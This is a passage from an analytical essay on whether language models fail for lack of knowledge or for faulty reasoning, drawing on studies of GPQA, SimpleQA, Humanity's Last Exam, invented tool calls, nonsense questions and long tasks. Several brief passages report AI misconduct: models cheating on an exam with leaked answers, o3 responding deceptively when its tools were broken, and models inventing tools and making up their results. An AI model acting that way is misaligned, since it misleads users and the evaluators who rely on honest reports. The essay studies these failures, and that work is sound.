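
score = w + (1 − w)/4

Qwen's scores imply that w was about 12% with its own facts and 30% with R1's. If R1's facts made recall perfect, then sⁿ is 0.30, and rᵏ is 0.12/0.30, or about 0.4. Perfect recall would raise w from 12% to 30%, while perfect reasoning with Qwen's own recall would raise it to about 40%. On these assumptions, reasoning is Qwen's bottleneck on GPQA. R1's facts still helped it more than training did, because they may have supplied nearly all the knowledge it lacked, whereas fine-tuning a model with 7 billion parameters improves its reasoning only partly.

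The same calculation for Llama gives about 25% with perfect recall and 22% with perfect reasoning, which is too close to tell which limits it more. The calculation also treats all questions as alike and assumes that R1's lists contain exactly the facts needed. If R1 omitted a needed fact or stated a false one, some of the remaining failures are failures of knowledge, not reasoning. The checks would not catch this, because they compare the facts with R1's reasoning and not with a textbook. If the lists gave away parts of the solution, the calculation underestimates how much reasoning matters.

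The models in these experiments are small, which limits how far the results apply. On the same GPQA questions, GPT-5 scored 79.2% at low reasoning effort without supplied facts, about 25 points above Qwen with every aid. By September 2026, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported 96.0% for that model on GPQA Diamond, a harder subset. Supplied facts can add little to such scores, so a test of frontier models needs questions they still fail.

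### Choosing questions by reasoning effort

Li and colleagues also tried to isolate questions that are hard to reason about. They combined ten science benchmarks into SciReas, a collection of 15,567 questions. They ran o3-mini and o4-mini on all of them at low and high reasoning effort, and kept the questions that a model failed at low effort but passed at high effort. These 1,260 questions form SciReas-Pro. The weights, and therefore the stored facts, are presumably the same at both settings, so the argument is that only reasoning can explain the difference.

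This comes close to defining reasoning as whatever more thinking improves. Calderon et al. and Gekhman et al. found that thinking also helps models recall facts, so a question can enter the set because the model needed more thinking to remember something. A question can also enter by luck, since a model with a 50% chance of answering it correctly at each setting will fail at low effort and pass at high effort one time in four.

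The rule also leaves out problems that a model gets wrong at both settings, which may be the ones that need the most reasoning. And it favours questions that contain numbers, on which Li and colleagues found that higher effort raises accuracy more. These make up 1,172 of the 1,260 questions in SciReas-Pro.

The published counts don't quite match the stated rule either. On SciBench, a set of 692 college-level problems, o3-mini's accuracy rose by 20.3 points from low to high effort, so at least 140 problems must have gone from wrong to right. SciReas-Pro contains only 40 SciBench problems, so the final selection was evidently stricter than keeping every question that either model flagged.

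To validate the set, Li and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to compare the failed and successful answers to each question. It attributed 91% of the failures to insufficient reasoning rather than missing knowledge, and the researchers did the same for 90% of a sample of 80. But a short wrong answer that omits a fact looks the same whether the model reasoned carelessly or couldn't recall the fact. Results from models that weren't used to select the questions are better evidence. The gap between scores at high and low reasoning effort grew from 3.0 points on SciReas to 12.2 on SciReas-Pro for GPT-5, and from 0.35 to 2.3 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. So the set does capture questions on which other models benefit from thinking, but it doesn't show why.

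Combining the two methods could show whether the SciReas-Pro questions test reasoning or recall. If models at low effort passed the questions once they had R1's facts, thinking had mainly helped them recall. If they still failed, the questions would be testing reasoning.

The 88 questions without numbers hint at the effect of mathematics training. Untrained Qwen got 11 right, the copy trained on mathematics 12, and the copy trained on science 21. If mathematics training makes scientific knowledge easier to reach, it barely helped on these questions. The questions are few, but the result suggests that the benefit may depend on how much a question resembles the training problems.

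### Search on short questions

Giving the model a search engine is the practical version of the same experiment, except that the model has to find the facts itself. On SimpleQA, search should remove nearly every failure caused by missing knowledge.

Published scores for DeepSeek V3.2 suggest that search removes most failures on SimpleQA. LLM Stats, a site that collects benchmark results, lists the Exp version at 97.1%, against an average of 37.8% for 44 models. Wizwand's *Knowledge Retrieval on SimpleQA* lists the Thinking version at 28.0%. Neither site specifies whether the model could search, but the 69-point gap is far too large to come from the difference between releases, so the higher score almost certainly comes from a run with search. If so, search removed about 96% of the failures. The comparison is uncontrolled, though, because the versions differ and developers reported all the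 scores on LLM Stats themselves.

In *SimpleQA Scores Are WAY off*, on a model's discussion page, phil111 makes the same point, objecting to developers publishing SimpleQA scores obtained with retrieval because nearly all models then score between about 80 and 90. Without retrieval, scores differ widely. Wizwand lists GPT-5 at 51.3% and Gemini 3 Pro at 69.3%. If the complaint is right, retrieval hides most of the differences in what models have stored.

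### Humanity's Last Exam with and without tools

Search helps much less on Humanity's Last Exam. The figures for Claude Mythos Preview come from a summary of Anthropic's tests, also titled *Humanity's Last Exam*. The figures for Mythos 5 come from a reader's list of results from the *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. LLM Reference's *HLE With Tools* gives DeepSeek's own figures for its model.

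| Model | Without tools | With tools | Gain | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 56.8% | 64.7% | 7.9 | 18% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 59.0% | 64.5% | 5.5 | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813 | 42.7% | 60.0% | 17.3 | 30% |

Tools removed at most 30% of these models' failures, compared with about 96% on SimpleQA. DeepSeek's model gained the most, and the gap between it and Mythos 5 shrank from 16.3 points to 4.5, as we would expect if search makes up for facts that a weaker model has not stored.

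However, besides searching, Mythos Preview could run code and work through up to 3 million tokens by condensing its earlier work. Both abilities help with reasoning, so the gain from facts alone is probably smaller than the table shows. Running the knowledge and reasoning halves of HLE-Diamond with only a search engine, then with only a code interpreter, would separate the help with facts from the help with reasoning.

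The exam's design also keeps the gain from search small. According to Live Science, its questions are meant to resist quick answers from the internet. A model can still find leaked answers, because people discuss the exam online. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic blocked known sources of leaked answers, had another model check the transcripts, and marked any answer taken from such a source as wrong. Anthropic (2026) lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score with tools from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check flagged three more cases of cheating. The checks evidently catch few leaks, but any they miss would make search look more useful than it is.

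The two Claude models with tools still fail on about 35% of the questions, but not all of these failures should be attributed to reasoning. The facts may not be online, or the model may search badly or trust the wrong page. Pham and colleagues (2026) found in *SealQA* that noisy search results can mislead even advanced reasoning models, and that more thinking did not reliably help GPT-5 or OpenAI's o-series. *Web Retrieval Flusters LLMs* describes a February 2026 test of six models with web search, using questions based on BBC News reports in six languages. The models were more likely to answer wrongly when they retrieved a document that lacked the necessary facts. A model with search can therefore still fail because it never obtained the fact, whereas listing the facts in the prompt at least ensures that the model has received them.

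## Experiments that add reasoning and count factual errors

Supplying facts shows how well a model does when it doesn't have to recall them. The opposite experiment is to improve the model's reasoning and count its false statements. If careless inference caused most of those statements, better reasoning should remove most of them. Researchers can improve reasoning by training a model to reason at length or by letting a trained model think before it answers, and the two methods may affect factual errors differently.

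### The extra answers of o3

In April 2025, OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* reported that both models hallucinated more than the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people that can be answered from public information. The table gives the results in percent. The last column is the share of questions that the model answered neither correctly nor incorrectly, presumably mostly abstentions.

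| Test | Model | Right | Wrong | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonQA | o1 | 47 | 16 | 37 |
| PersonQA | o3 | 59 | 33 | 8 |
| PersonQA | o4-mini | 36 | 48 | 16 |
| SimpleQA | o1 | 47 | 44 | 9 |
| SimpleQA | o3 | 49 | 51 | 0 |
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 20 | 79 | 1 |

On PersonQA, o3 gave 29 more answers per hundred questions than o1, with 12 more right and 17 more wrong. OpenAI also described this as a tendency to make more claims overall, both accurate and inaccurate, and wrote that the cause needed more research. It had expected o4-mini to do worse because smaller models know less about the world.

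One reasoning model recalled more than another and was also much less likely to abstain. Because all three models are reasoning models, the comparison cannot show how adding reasoning affects a model that lacks it.

Later models did not follow this pattern. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) compares o3 with its successor, gpt-5-thinking, on prompts typical of ChatGPT use, with web browsing on. Gpt-5-thinking's share of factual claims containing an error was 65% lower, and its share of responses with at least one major error was 78% lower. A model graded the responses, and people who checked its judgements agreed with it 75% of the time. The difference was small on SimpleQA without web access, where gpt-5-thinking got 55% right and 40% wrong and o3, in the same comparison, got 54% right and 46% wrong. The card's section on hallucination gives no PersonQA score.

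The same card also includes gpt-5-main, a model that answers without long thinking. It got 46% of SimpleQA questions right and 47% wrong. The thinking model got more right and fewer wrong, although the two models may differ in other ways.

The improvement did not hold in every later release. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 tops benchmarks but still hallucinates frequently* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 had 57% accuracy on AA-Omniscience, the highest of any model at the time, but a hallucination rate of 86%, which means it answered about 37% of all questions wrongly. The rate then fell by almost half from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra while their general ability scores stayed the same, so something besides reasoning ability must influence how readily a model guesses.

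### Three ways to train a reasoning model

One candidate is the training recipe. In *Are Reasoning Models More Prone to Hallucination?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared published reasoning models with the models they came from, or the closest available relatives. They grouped the reasoning models by training method: fine-tuning on long written reasoning followed by reinforcement learning, reinforcement learning alone, or fine-tuning alone, usually on reasoning copied from a stronger model (distillation). The table shows accuracy before and after this training on SimpleQA and on TriviaQA, an easier factual test.

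| Training | Reasoning model | SimpleQA | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | DeepSeek-R1 | 23.8 → 28.5 | 76.8 → 79.0 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-9B | 3.5 → 4.5 | 48.2 → 50.6 |
| | GLM-4-Z1-32B | 8.4 → 9.0 | 68.1 → 70.8 |
| Reinforcement learning only | MiMo-7B-RL-Zero | 4.9 → 1.8 | 45.4 → 15.5 |
| | DeepMath-Zero | 5.3 → 5.9 | 54.5 → 34.4 |
| | DAPO-Qwen-32B | 9.7 → 5.9 | 64.1 → 58.5 |
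| Fine-tuning only | R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 7.2 → 3.9 | 63.2 → 47.2 |
| | R1-Distill-Llama-70B | 21.9 → 16.9 | 74.1 → 75.2 |

The full sequence helped a little every time, and the shortcuts usually hurt. Model size alone does not explain the difference, since the GLM model with 9 billion parameters improved and the MiMo model with 7 billion lost two thirds of its TriviaQA score. But Yao and colleagues trained none of these models. Large companies use the full sequence for their flagship products, which also get more data and testing, so its advantage may partly come from the extra data and testing.

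The study's measure is also broader than its title suggests. It counts only right answers, so abstentions and responses that never reach an answer lower the score too. Those unfinished responses turn out to matter to the results.

Yao and colleagues found two behaviours in the wrong outputs of reasoning models that they did not find in those of two comparable models without reasoning training. One is flaw repetition, in which the model keeps returning to the same faulty line of thought. When asked what a character says about fear in an episode of *House of the Dragon*, DeepMath-Zero kept repeating one invented quotation and never answered. The other is a mismatch between the model's thinking and its answer. When asked who founded the Red Hot Peppers, a distilled Qwen model settled on Freddie Keppard in its thinking, which matched the answer key, but then answered Fred Hager.

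A judge model found flaw repetition in 17.8% of DeepMath-Zero's failures on SimpleQA and a mismatch in 4.6%. For GLM-4-Z1-32B, which had the full training, the figures were 5.6% and 1.0%. Most failures involved neither behaviour, but the two could still explain much of the accuracy lost in training. On TriviaQA, they occurred in at most 19% of DeepMath-Zero's failures, or about 12 of every 100 questions, and training had lowered its accuracy by 20 points. If the original model would have answered all of those questions correctly, the two behaviours account for up to three fifths of the drop.

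In that case, much of the loss would come from failing to finish or report an answer, with the fact still in the weights. The size of the weight changes also supports this explanation. Of the four models that Yao and colleagues measured, DeepMath-Zero had changed least from its starting point, and GLM-4-Z1-32B, which improved, had changed nearly 300 times as much. Widespread forgetting is unlikely to explain DeepMath-Zero's 20-point drop after such a small change.

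The shortcuts also harmed calibration. Yao and colleagues asked each question ten times and measured the model's confidence as the share of responses that gave the most common answer. The average gap between confidence and accuracy fell from 0.146 to 0.120 for GLM-4-Z1-32B and rose from 0.114 to 0.156 for DeepMath-Zero. They also claim that the lost information about uncertainty is missing even from the models' hidden states, but the evidence for this is weaker. It comes from probes that predict whether an answer will be right, and nine of the ten probe accuracies in the paper's table are identical to the same models' TriviaQA scores, which suggests a copying error. One of the nine is 15.5%, far below chance for a yes-or-no prediction.

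### Tools that do not exist

Comparing finished models leaves many differences uncontrolled. In *The Reasoning Trap* (2025, revised April 2026), Yin, Sha and colleagues trained a model and varied its reasoning. They counted invented tools instead of false facts. For example, a user might ask for the current time in Park Forest Village when the model has no clock. The honest response is to say so, but a model may write a call to a clock function that doesn't exist and then make up the result.

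The test has two versions, each with 296 requests that only one particular tool could fulfil. The model has no tools in one version and an irrelevant tool in the other, such as a calculator for a question about the weather. Annotators removed requests that a model could partly answer from its own knowledge. A judge model flags each response that invents a tool or misuses the irrelevant one, and the hallucination rate is the share of responses flagged. Neither version allows a correct answer, so the test measures only whether the model abstains or makes something up.

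Yin and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two copies of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on tasks that require tools. One copy had to reason before it acted, and the other called tools directly. The data, reward and settings were otherwise the same.

| Qwen2.5-7B | No tool, % flagged | Irrelevant tool, % flagged | Reward on tool tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8 | 54.7 | 0.22 |
| Trained without thinking | 41.4 | 63.6 | 0.28 |
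| Trained with thinking | 90.2 | 100.0 | 0.45 |
| With thinking, plus an instruction | 87.5 | 98.9 | 0.44 |
| With thinking, plus preference training | 55.8 | 71.4 | 0.34 |

Reinforcement learning alone added about 7 points to the rate with no tool, and training with thinking added 55. This is the best causal evidence in the paper because so little else differed between the copies. However, the copy trained with thinking also improved far more at using tools, with its reward rising by 0.23, compared with 0.06 for the other copy. The extra inventions may come from the thinking or from a stronger tendency to use tools. Comparing the copy trained without thinking to an earlier checkpoint of the thinking copy with the same reward would help to tell these apart.

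Yin and colleagues ran two other controls. In the first, they trained the same starting model on grade-school mathematics without tools. Hallucination rates still rose steadily, so practice at calling tools can't be the whole cause. They did not repeat this training with thinking turned off. In the second, they checked whether the model trained on tool tasks had simply become worse at following instructions. Its scores on two instruction-following tests fell by only 2.6 and 1.4 points, and its score on an independent test of tool use rose from 13.6 to 23.5.

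The last two rows of the table show two remedies. Telling the model not to use tools it had not been given barely helped. Preference training, which teaches a model to favour one response in a pair, helped more. The favoured response admitted that the tool was missing or, if the tool was available, used it. This training cut the rate with no tool from 90.2% to 55.8%, but it also removed almost half of the gain in reward.

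Yin and colleagues conclude in *The Reasoning Trap* that reducing hallucination "unavoidably degrades utility", but results from one preference method on one small model can't establish that. OpenAI's results with gpt-5-thinking suggest otherwise. During training, OpenAI gave the model tasks with disabled tools or missing inputs and rewarded it for admitting it could not complete them. When its browsing tools were broken, it responded deceptively 11% of the time, compared with 61% for o3, and its accuracy on SimpleQA did not fall. The two OpenAI models differ in more than this training, but the result shows that a strong reasoning model need not behave like the one Yin and colleagues tested.

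### The same weights with thinking on and off

Some models can answer with or without thinking, so the two modes can be compared without changing the weights. Yao and colleagues ran Qwen3-32B in both modes on factual questions, and Yin and colleagues did the same with that model and a smaller Qwen3 model on their tool requests. *HalluWorld* (2026) adds a third comparison, with questions about a world described in the prompt. Its perceptual questions can be answered by reading the description carefully, while its causal questions require the model to work out what would happen next.

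| What the test counts | Model | Thinking off, % | Thinking on, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers, SimpleQA | Qwen3-32B | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| Right answers, TriviaQA | Qwen3-32B | 61.1 | 65.1 |
| Invented tools, none available | Qwen3-8B | 4.1 | 5.4 |
| Invented tools, none available | Qwen3-32B | 5.1 | 8.8 |
| Invented or misused tools, irrelevant one available | Qwen3-8B | 36.2 | 56.8 |
| Invented or misused tools, irrelevant one available | Qwen3-32B | 46.6 | 50.7 |
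| Perceptual errors, HalluWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.8 | 1.1 |
| Perceptual errors, HalluWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.7 | 1.7 |
| Causal errors, HalluWorld | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 19.7 | 24.0 |
| Causal errors, HalluWorld | Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.1 | 25.2 |

Most of these effects are small compared with those of training. The rise from 4.1% to 5.4%, for example, is four more requests out of 296. Only Qwen3-8B with an irrelevant tool shows a large increase. Qwen3-32B also had the full reasoning training, yet with no tool available it invented one in at most 8.8% of cases, while Qwen2.5-7B did so in 34.8% before any such training. Reasoning training evidently does not have to make a model invent tools.

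The *HalluWorld* results suggest that more thinking hurts when the model has to imagine a sequence of events. The paper hypothesizes that each extra step is another opportunity to add something unsupported, whereas more thinking gives the model more chances to find an answer that is already in the text.

*PhantomBench* (2026), which tests how models respond to things that do not exist, found that reasoning models hallucinated more than models without reasoning training, but a larger thinking budget did not raise the rate. gpt-oss-20b hallucinated less at its medium setting than at its low one. At the medium and high settings, the model often reached the length limit before finishing, so its rates there are harder to interpret. Still, the results are easier to explain if reasoning training causes the errors than if longer thinking does.

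No experiment here fully crosses how a model was trained with whether it thinks during the test. A full version would test both of Yin and colleagues' trained copies with thinking allowed and with thinking suppressed. If the copy trained with thinking still invented tools when thinking was suppressed, the cause would be what it had learned. If it stopped inventing them, the cause would be the thinking itself.

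### Questions that make no sense

A model can also fail by accepting a question's premise when it should reject it. BullshitBench, by Peter Gostev of the model-comparison site Arena, consists of 100 plausible but meaningless questions from software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One question is how switching from tabs to spaces in a company's code will affect customer retention over the next two quarters. Three judge models classify each response as clearly rejecting the premise, partly challenging it or accepting it.

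The Decoder reports that GPT-5.5 clearly pushed back on about 45% of the questions and GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computation, on about 35%. Gostev attributes this to models often using the extra thinking to rationalize the nonsense. Arena suggests that training has taught them to solve whatever problem they receive without checking whether it should be answered. A model that can write code presumably knows that customers never see the code's indentation, so these failures don't come from missing knowledge.

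The gap between the two versions of GPT-5.5 is weak evidence on its own, because a 10-point difference on 100 questions could arise by chance. An unsigned critique titled *BullshitBench v2* reanalysed 8,000 published responses, including 25 pairs in which the same model answered at different reasoning levels. More reasoning helped in eight pairs, hurt in eleven and made no clear difference in six. It tended to help Anthropic's models and to hurt those from OpenAI and Google.

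The critique also disputes what the score measures. One response from Gemini 2.0 Flash stated that "Fiduciary Intensity" is not a standard legal term, then proposed a way to measure it. All three judges gave it zero because it went on to answer. About 6% of responses in the lowest category contained explicit signs that the model had detected the nonsense. Reasoning made most models outside the Claude family write longer answers, where an objection is easier to miss, so some of the apparent harm may be a change in style. Still, a confident method for measuring something meaningless misleads the user even if the model detected the problem.

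Differences between developers are much larger than the effect of reasoning. In Arena's results, rates of clear pushback ranged from 2% to 91%, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 scoring highest. The earlier Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43% and 79%. Arena infers that developers can train this ability directly, which fits the results on broken tools.

### When wrong answers agree

A common defence against errors is to ask a model the same question several times and take the most common answer. This is called self-consistency, and it assumes that a model that doesn't know will give scattered answers. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested that assumption on two Qwen3 models with thinking on and off. Each model answered every question eight times. If n of the answers to a question are wrong and nₐ of those give the particular wrong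 answer a, the collision index is

C = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

This is the chance that two wrong answers picked at random are the same.

Suppose a model answers the potassium chlorate question eight times and gets the right answer, 19.2 g, three times. Without thinking, its five wrong answers might be 12.8, 9.6, 28.8, 16.0 and 6.4 g. No two of these match, so C is 0 and 19.2 g wins the vote. With thinking, four of the five might be 12.8 g and the other 9.6 g. Then C is 4 · 3/(5 · 4) = 0.6, and 12.8 g wins by four votes to three, even though the model was right just as often. If all eight answers were 12.8 g, a tester who treats agreement as a sign of knowledge would completely trust a wrong answer.

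Althoubi compared both models with and without thinking on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and general knowledge, and found more collisions with thinking in all ten comparisons. For the smaller model, the index rose from 0.38 to 0.51 on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and from 0.65 to 0.77 on GPQA Diamond. The two modes don't fail on the same questions, so Althoubi repeated the comparison using only questions that both modes got wrong at least twice. The index rose in all nine comparisons with enough data. However, both models come from one family, and none of the benchmarks tests only recall.

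A natural explanation, which Althoubi did not test, is that thinking corrects careless slips, which vary between attempts, but leaves errors from wrong facts, which recur. A model that checks its arithmetic will stop answering 28.8 g, but if it has learned that the ratio of chlorate to oxygen is one to one, it will answer 12.8 g every time. In the success formula, s has improved and r has not. Voting would then help least with the errors that come from wrong facts.

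The harm in practice is smaller than the example suggests because thinking also makes wrong answers rarer. It cut the share of questions on which fewer than half of the answers were right from 37% to 14%. On those questions, majority voting still picked the right answer about 10% of the time for reasoning models and 14% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Weighting the votes by various signs of confidence did not reliably beat a plain majority in any of the 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark.

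Responses to a factual question can also agree on an answer when the reasoning behind them is made up. *Joint Evaluation of Answer and Reasoning Consistency for Hallucination Detection* (Wang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes a small distilled model that was asked which city is home to the headquarters of a multinational company founded by Robert Smith. Three of its four responses gave New York, but each named a different company: Smith Barney, a firm called "Smith & Nance" and the advertising agency Ogilvy. The model would look consistent to someone who checked only the answers. Wang and colleagues therefore compare the reasoning across responses as well, and report that this detects hallucinations better than methods that compare answers alone.

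### More facts and more guesses

None of this contradicts the finding that thinking helps models recall facts. The related details that thinking brings up may lead a model to the right answer, but they may also support a plausible wrong one and lead the model to answer when it would otherwise have abstained. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) found signs of both effects when it used Qwen3 models to detect hallucinations in other text. With thinking on, the models found more of the false statements and also gave fewer "uncertain" verdicts.

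When a model switches from answering directly to thinking, the change in its accuracy is the share of questions that go from wrong to right minus the share that go from right to wrong. Qwen3-32B's gain of 4 points on TriviaQA could mean that thinking corrected its answers to 4% of the questions and spoiled none, or that it corrected 10% and spoiled 6%. *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization* (2026) therefore tracks each question individually. The paper calls a change from right to wrong "thinking-induced hallucination" and points out that thinking creates no new evidence when the model's knowledge is uncertain. Counting abstentions separately would show how many of the new errors had previously been admissions of ignorance.

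Many factual errors that models make while reasoning concern facts they have stored. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) classed nearly 70% of the false statements it examined in models' reasoning steps as cases where the model had the relevant knowledge but the surrounding reasoning led it to state something false. That share depends on how one tests what a model knows. A test that asks for each fact separately would miss these errors.

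On PersonQA, o3 gave 12 more right answers and 17 more wrong answers per hundred questions than o1, so which model did better depends on how much a wrong answer matters. If a right answer adds one point, o3 scores higher only if a wrong answer subtracts less than 12/17 of a point, or about 0.7.

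## Experiments that test the reasoning itself

The experiments described so far changed the facts available to a model or the amount of thinking it did. Researchers can also change the problem so that it needs the same facts but leaves more room for error. If the model then fails more often, the extra failures can't be due to a fact missing from its weights.

### A misleading detail

*Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) tried this with an exam of 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem has one verified answer and comes in two versions. One version adds a red herring, a passage of typically 37 words that looks relevant but changes neither the answer nor the method. Akimitsu withholds the problems to keep them out of training data. In the potassium chlorate question, a comparable passage might give the volume of the flask.

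Thirty-eight models answered each version ten times, five with a request for an explanation and five without. They had no tools, and each attempt was a separate conversation. Without the red herring, the models got 58.7% right. The red herring lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points on average, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

A model that never learned a formula will fail both versions, so missing knowledge cannot account for the drop. Poor recall still could, because a misleading passage may prompt a model to retrieve the wrong formula. The exam has no version with a neutral passage of the same length, so it cannot show how much of the drop comes simply from added text. The drop also does not explain why models failed 41% of the problems without a red herring.

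The grading seems sound. A model that did not take the exam marked most of the answers, and a second model agreed with it on 97.6% of the answers they both marked. The drop was larger, at 21 points, on answers simple enough to grade by a fixed rule.

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning ability offers no protection, because the drop in percentage points did not differ detectably between models that reason by default and those that don't. The last column of this table, calculated from the other figures, gives the share of right answers that each group lost.

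| Models | No red herring | Red herring | Drop, points | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason by default (17) | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
| Can reason, but not by default (16) | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode (5) | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

By that measure, the red herring hurt models without a reasoning mode almost twice as much. The measure is arguably fairer, since a red herring can't spoil an answer that was already wrong. Akimitsu similarly reports that leaving out the problems a model never solved even without the red herring raises the average drop from 12.6 to 17.1 points. However, the groups differ in more than reasoning, and the last group has only five models.

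Reasoning also changed how much the answers varied. Akimitsu scored consistency as 1 − a/5, where a is the number of times a model's final answer changed over five attempts. The red herring lowered this score by 0.015 for models that reason by default, or about one more change in every 13 sets of five. It raised the score by about 0.017 for models with no reasoning mode. Akimitsu interprets this to mean that models with no reasoning mode keep giving the same wrong answer, while reasoning models switch between answers.

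Differences in method may explain why that seems to conflict with Althoubi's finding that thinking makes wrong answers more alike. Althoubi counted only wrong answers and switched thinking on and off in the same models, whereas Akimitsu counted right answers too and compared different models. A model that went from always being right to being right three times in five would therefore also lose consistency on Akimitsu's score.

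When Akimitsu asked for an explanation, the red herring cut the share with correct reasoning from 57.9% to 45.9%, but the share in which the answer followed from the reasoning barely changed, from 85.9% to 84.6%. This suggests that the errors came mostly from following a wrong approach coherently, so a reader who checked only whether the reasoning supports the answer would miss such errors. Asking for an explanation raised accuracy by about 6 points but did not detectably reduce the damage from the red herring.

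### Knowing a rule and applying it

In *The Knowledge-Reasoning Dissociation*, Jullien, Valentino and Freitas (2025) gave six models a short clinical premise and a statement, and asked whether the premise implied the statement, contradicted it or left it open. They also used separate true-or-false questions to test whether the models had the medical knowledge behind each item. Akimitsu did not separately check whether the models knew the economics.

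One premise describes a 68-year-old woman with type 2 diabetes and severe kidney disease who takes 1,000 mg of metformin twice a day. According to the statement, the treatment should improve her blood sugar, reduce her cardiovascular risk and protect her kidneys. The expected answer is "contradiction", because metformin can cause a dangerous build-up of lactic acid in patients with such poor kidney function. In the two knowledge questions, the model has to judge whether this dose carries that danger for such patients, and whether the dose is acceptable and carries no added risk.

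Jullien and colleagues report an average accuracy of 91.8% on the knowledge questions and 25% on the inferences, but their scores for individual models average 21% on the inferences. The table shows those individual scores averaged over six models and two kinds of prompt. It lists OpenAI's o3 separately, with a prompt to reason step by step.

| The inference requires | Knowledge, all models | Inference, all models | Inference, o3 |
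|---|---|---|---|
| Telling cause from association | 93% | 46% | 72% |
| Combining drug, dose and diagnosis | 96% | 5% | 0% |
| Weighing evidence against a doctor's claim | 93% | 24% | 17% |
| Judging risk by severity as well as frequency | 86% | 9% | 0% |

Jullien and colleagues conclude that the models have the knowledge but lack the internal structure to use it. Random guessing among three labels would be right about 33% of the time, so accuracy of 5% or 0% means that the models agreed on some other label. They may have made the same error, but they may also have understood the labels differently. In the metformin case, a model may know that the dose is dangerous and still answer "neutral", because a dangerous dose can lower blood sugar.

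The paper is inconsistent about one label. In one item, 8 of 20 wounds treated with a silver cream healed within 14 days, and the statement says that the cream speeds healing. The claim is unresolved without an untreated group, and the paper's discussion of this item treats "neutral" as correct. But the template for such items labels them "contradiction". If the scoring followed the template, models lost points for reasoning correctly.

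The knowledge questions are also easier because they state the relevant fact. A model that recognizes the danger of metformin when a question mentions it may not think of it unprompted. In another item, a man has had a blocked nose, fatigue and muscle pain for months, and the model has to realize that these could be signs of a rare inflammation of the blood vessels. Failing to think of the disease looks like the recall failures that Calderon and colleagues found on WikiProfile. Adding the true knowledge statement to each premise would separate failures of recall from failures of reasoning. If accuracy then rose sharply, the models had mainly failed to recall the fact.

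There were only ten items of each kind, and all six models date from 2025 or earlier, so the results cannot show whether the gap persists in 2026 models. Akimitsu's exam did include newer models, among them GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and most of them still lost accuracy because of a detail they should have ignored. But the exam had no separate questions about the economics, so it can't show whether the models had learned the rules they failed to apply.

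### A hundred easy steps

A model can also fail a task just because the task is long. By the success formula, a model that is 99% accurate per step has a 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 chance of completing 100 steps without a mistake.

Sinha and colleagues turn the calculation around to find H, the number of steps that a model with accuracy p can complete with probability q:

H = ln q / ln p

Raising p from 0.99 to 0.999 increases the length of task that a model has an even chance of completing from 69 steps to 693. The same improvement would raise the score on a benchmark of single steps by only 0.9 percentage points.

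Their running-total task supplies both the facts and the plan. Without thinking, Qwen3-32B got almost every first step right, but fewer than half of its runs were still free of errors after 15 steps. If accuracy had stayed constant, it would have to be about 95.5% or lower per step to produce that result. First-step accuracy was higher than that, so the model must have become less accurate as it went on.

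Sinha and colleagues edited the record of earlier answers to separate the effect of text length from the effect of earlier errors. When the record contained only correct totals, the smaller models were still less accurate at step 100 than at the start, which suggests that length itself reduced their accuracy. The largest models they tested, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, remained nearly perfect, but the planted errors described earlier made even these models less accurate. A step counts as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even when that total is wrong, so this drop was not just old errors carried forward.

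An invented example shows how this breaks the assumption of independence. Suppose accuracy is 99% per step until the first mistake and 90% afterwards. The chance of 100 flawless steps is still 37%, because accuracy never drops in a flawless run. But the average number of mistakes per run rises from 1 to about 4.3. A tester who pooled the steps from all runs would measure an accuracy of 95.7% and predict that only about 1% of runs would be flawless, instead of 37%.

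The effect of earlier mistakes therefore matters most for tasks on which a few errors can be tolerated or repaired, because if a single error ruins the task, later errors make no difference. Sinha and colleagues also read annotated failures of agents on three more realistic benchmarks and judged that between 20% and 48% resembled this pattern, with the agent repeating or building on its own mistakes. They acknowledge that judging whether a step is correct is subjective in such tasks.

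The models that used thinking may have avoided this effect because their thinking did not refer back to earlier answers. Deleting old answers from the prompt also helped models that did not use thinking, though this only works when a task doesn't depend on much earlier steps. Asking models to check their previous total gave mixed results, partly because they made arithmetic errors while checking.

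Thinking also let models add many more numbers in a single response. DeepSeek-V3 could not reliably add more than six numbers without writing out its steps, while R1, its thinking counterpart, managed over 100. When required to succeed 80% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120 steps, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would imply roughly one mistake in 10,000 steps.

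### The dispute over The Illusion of Thinking

Three months earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) had used long tasks to argue that reasoning models have a fundamental limit. The tasks were four puzzles whose rules are in the prompt. The best known is the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Checker Jumping requires swapping two rows of checkers, and Blocks World requires rearranging stacks of blocks. In River Crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another agent unless their own agent is present.

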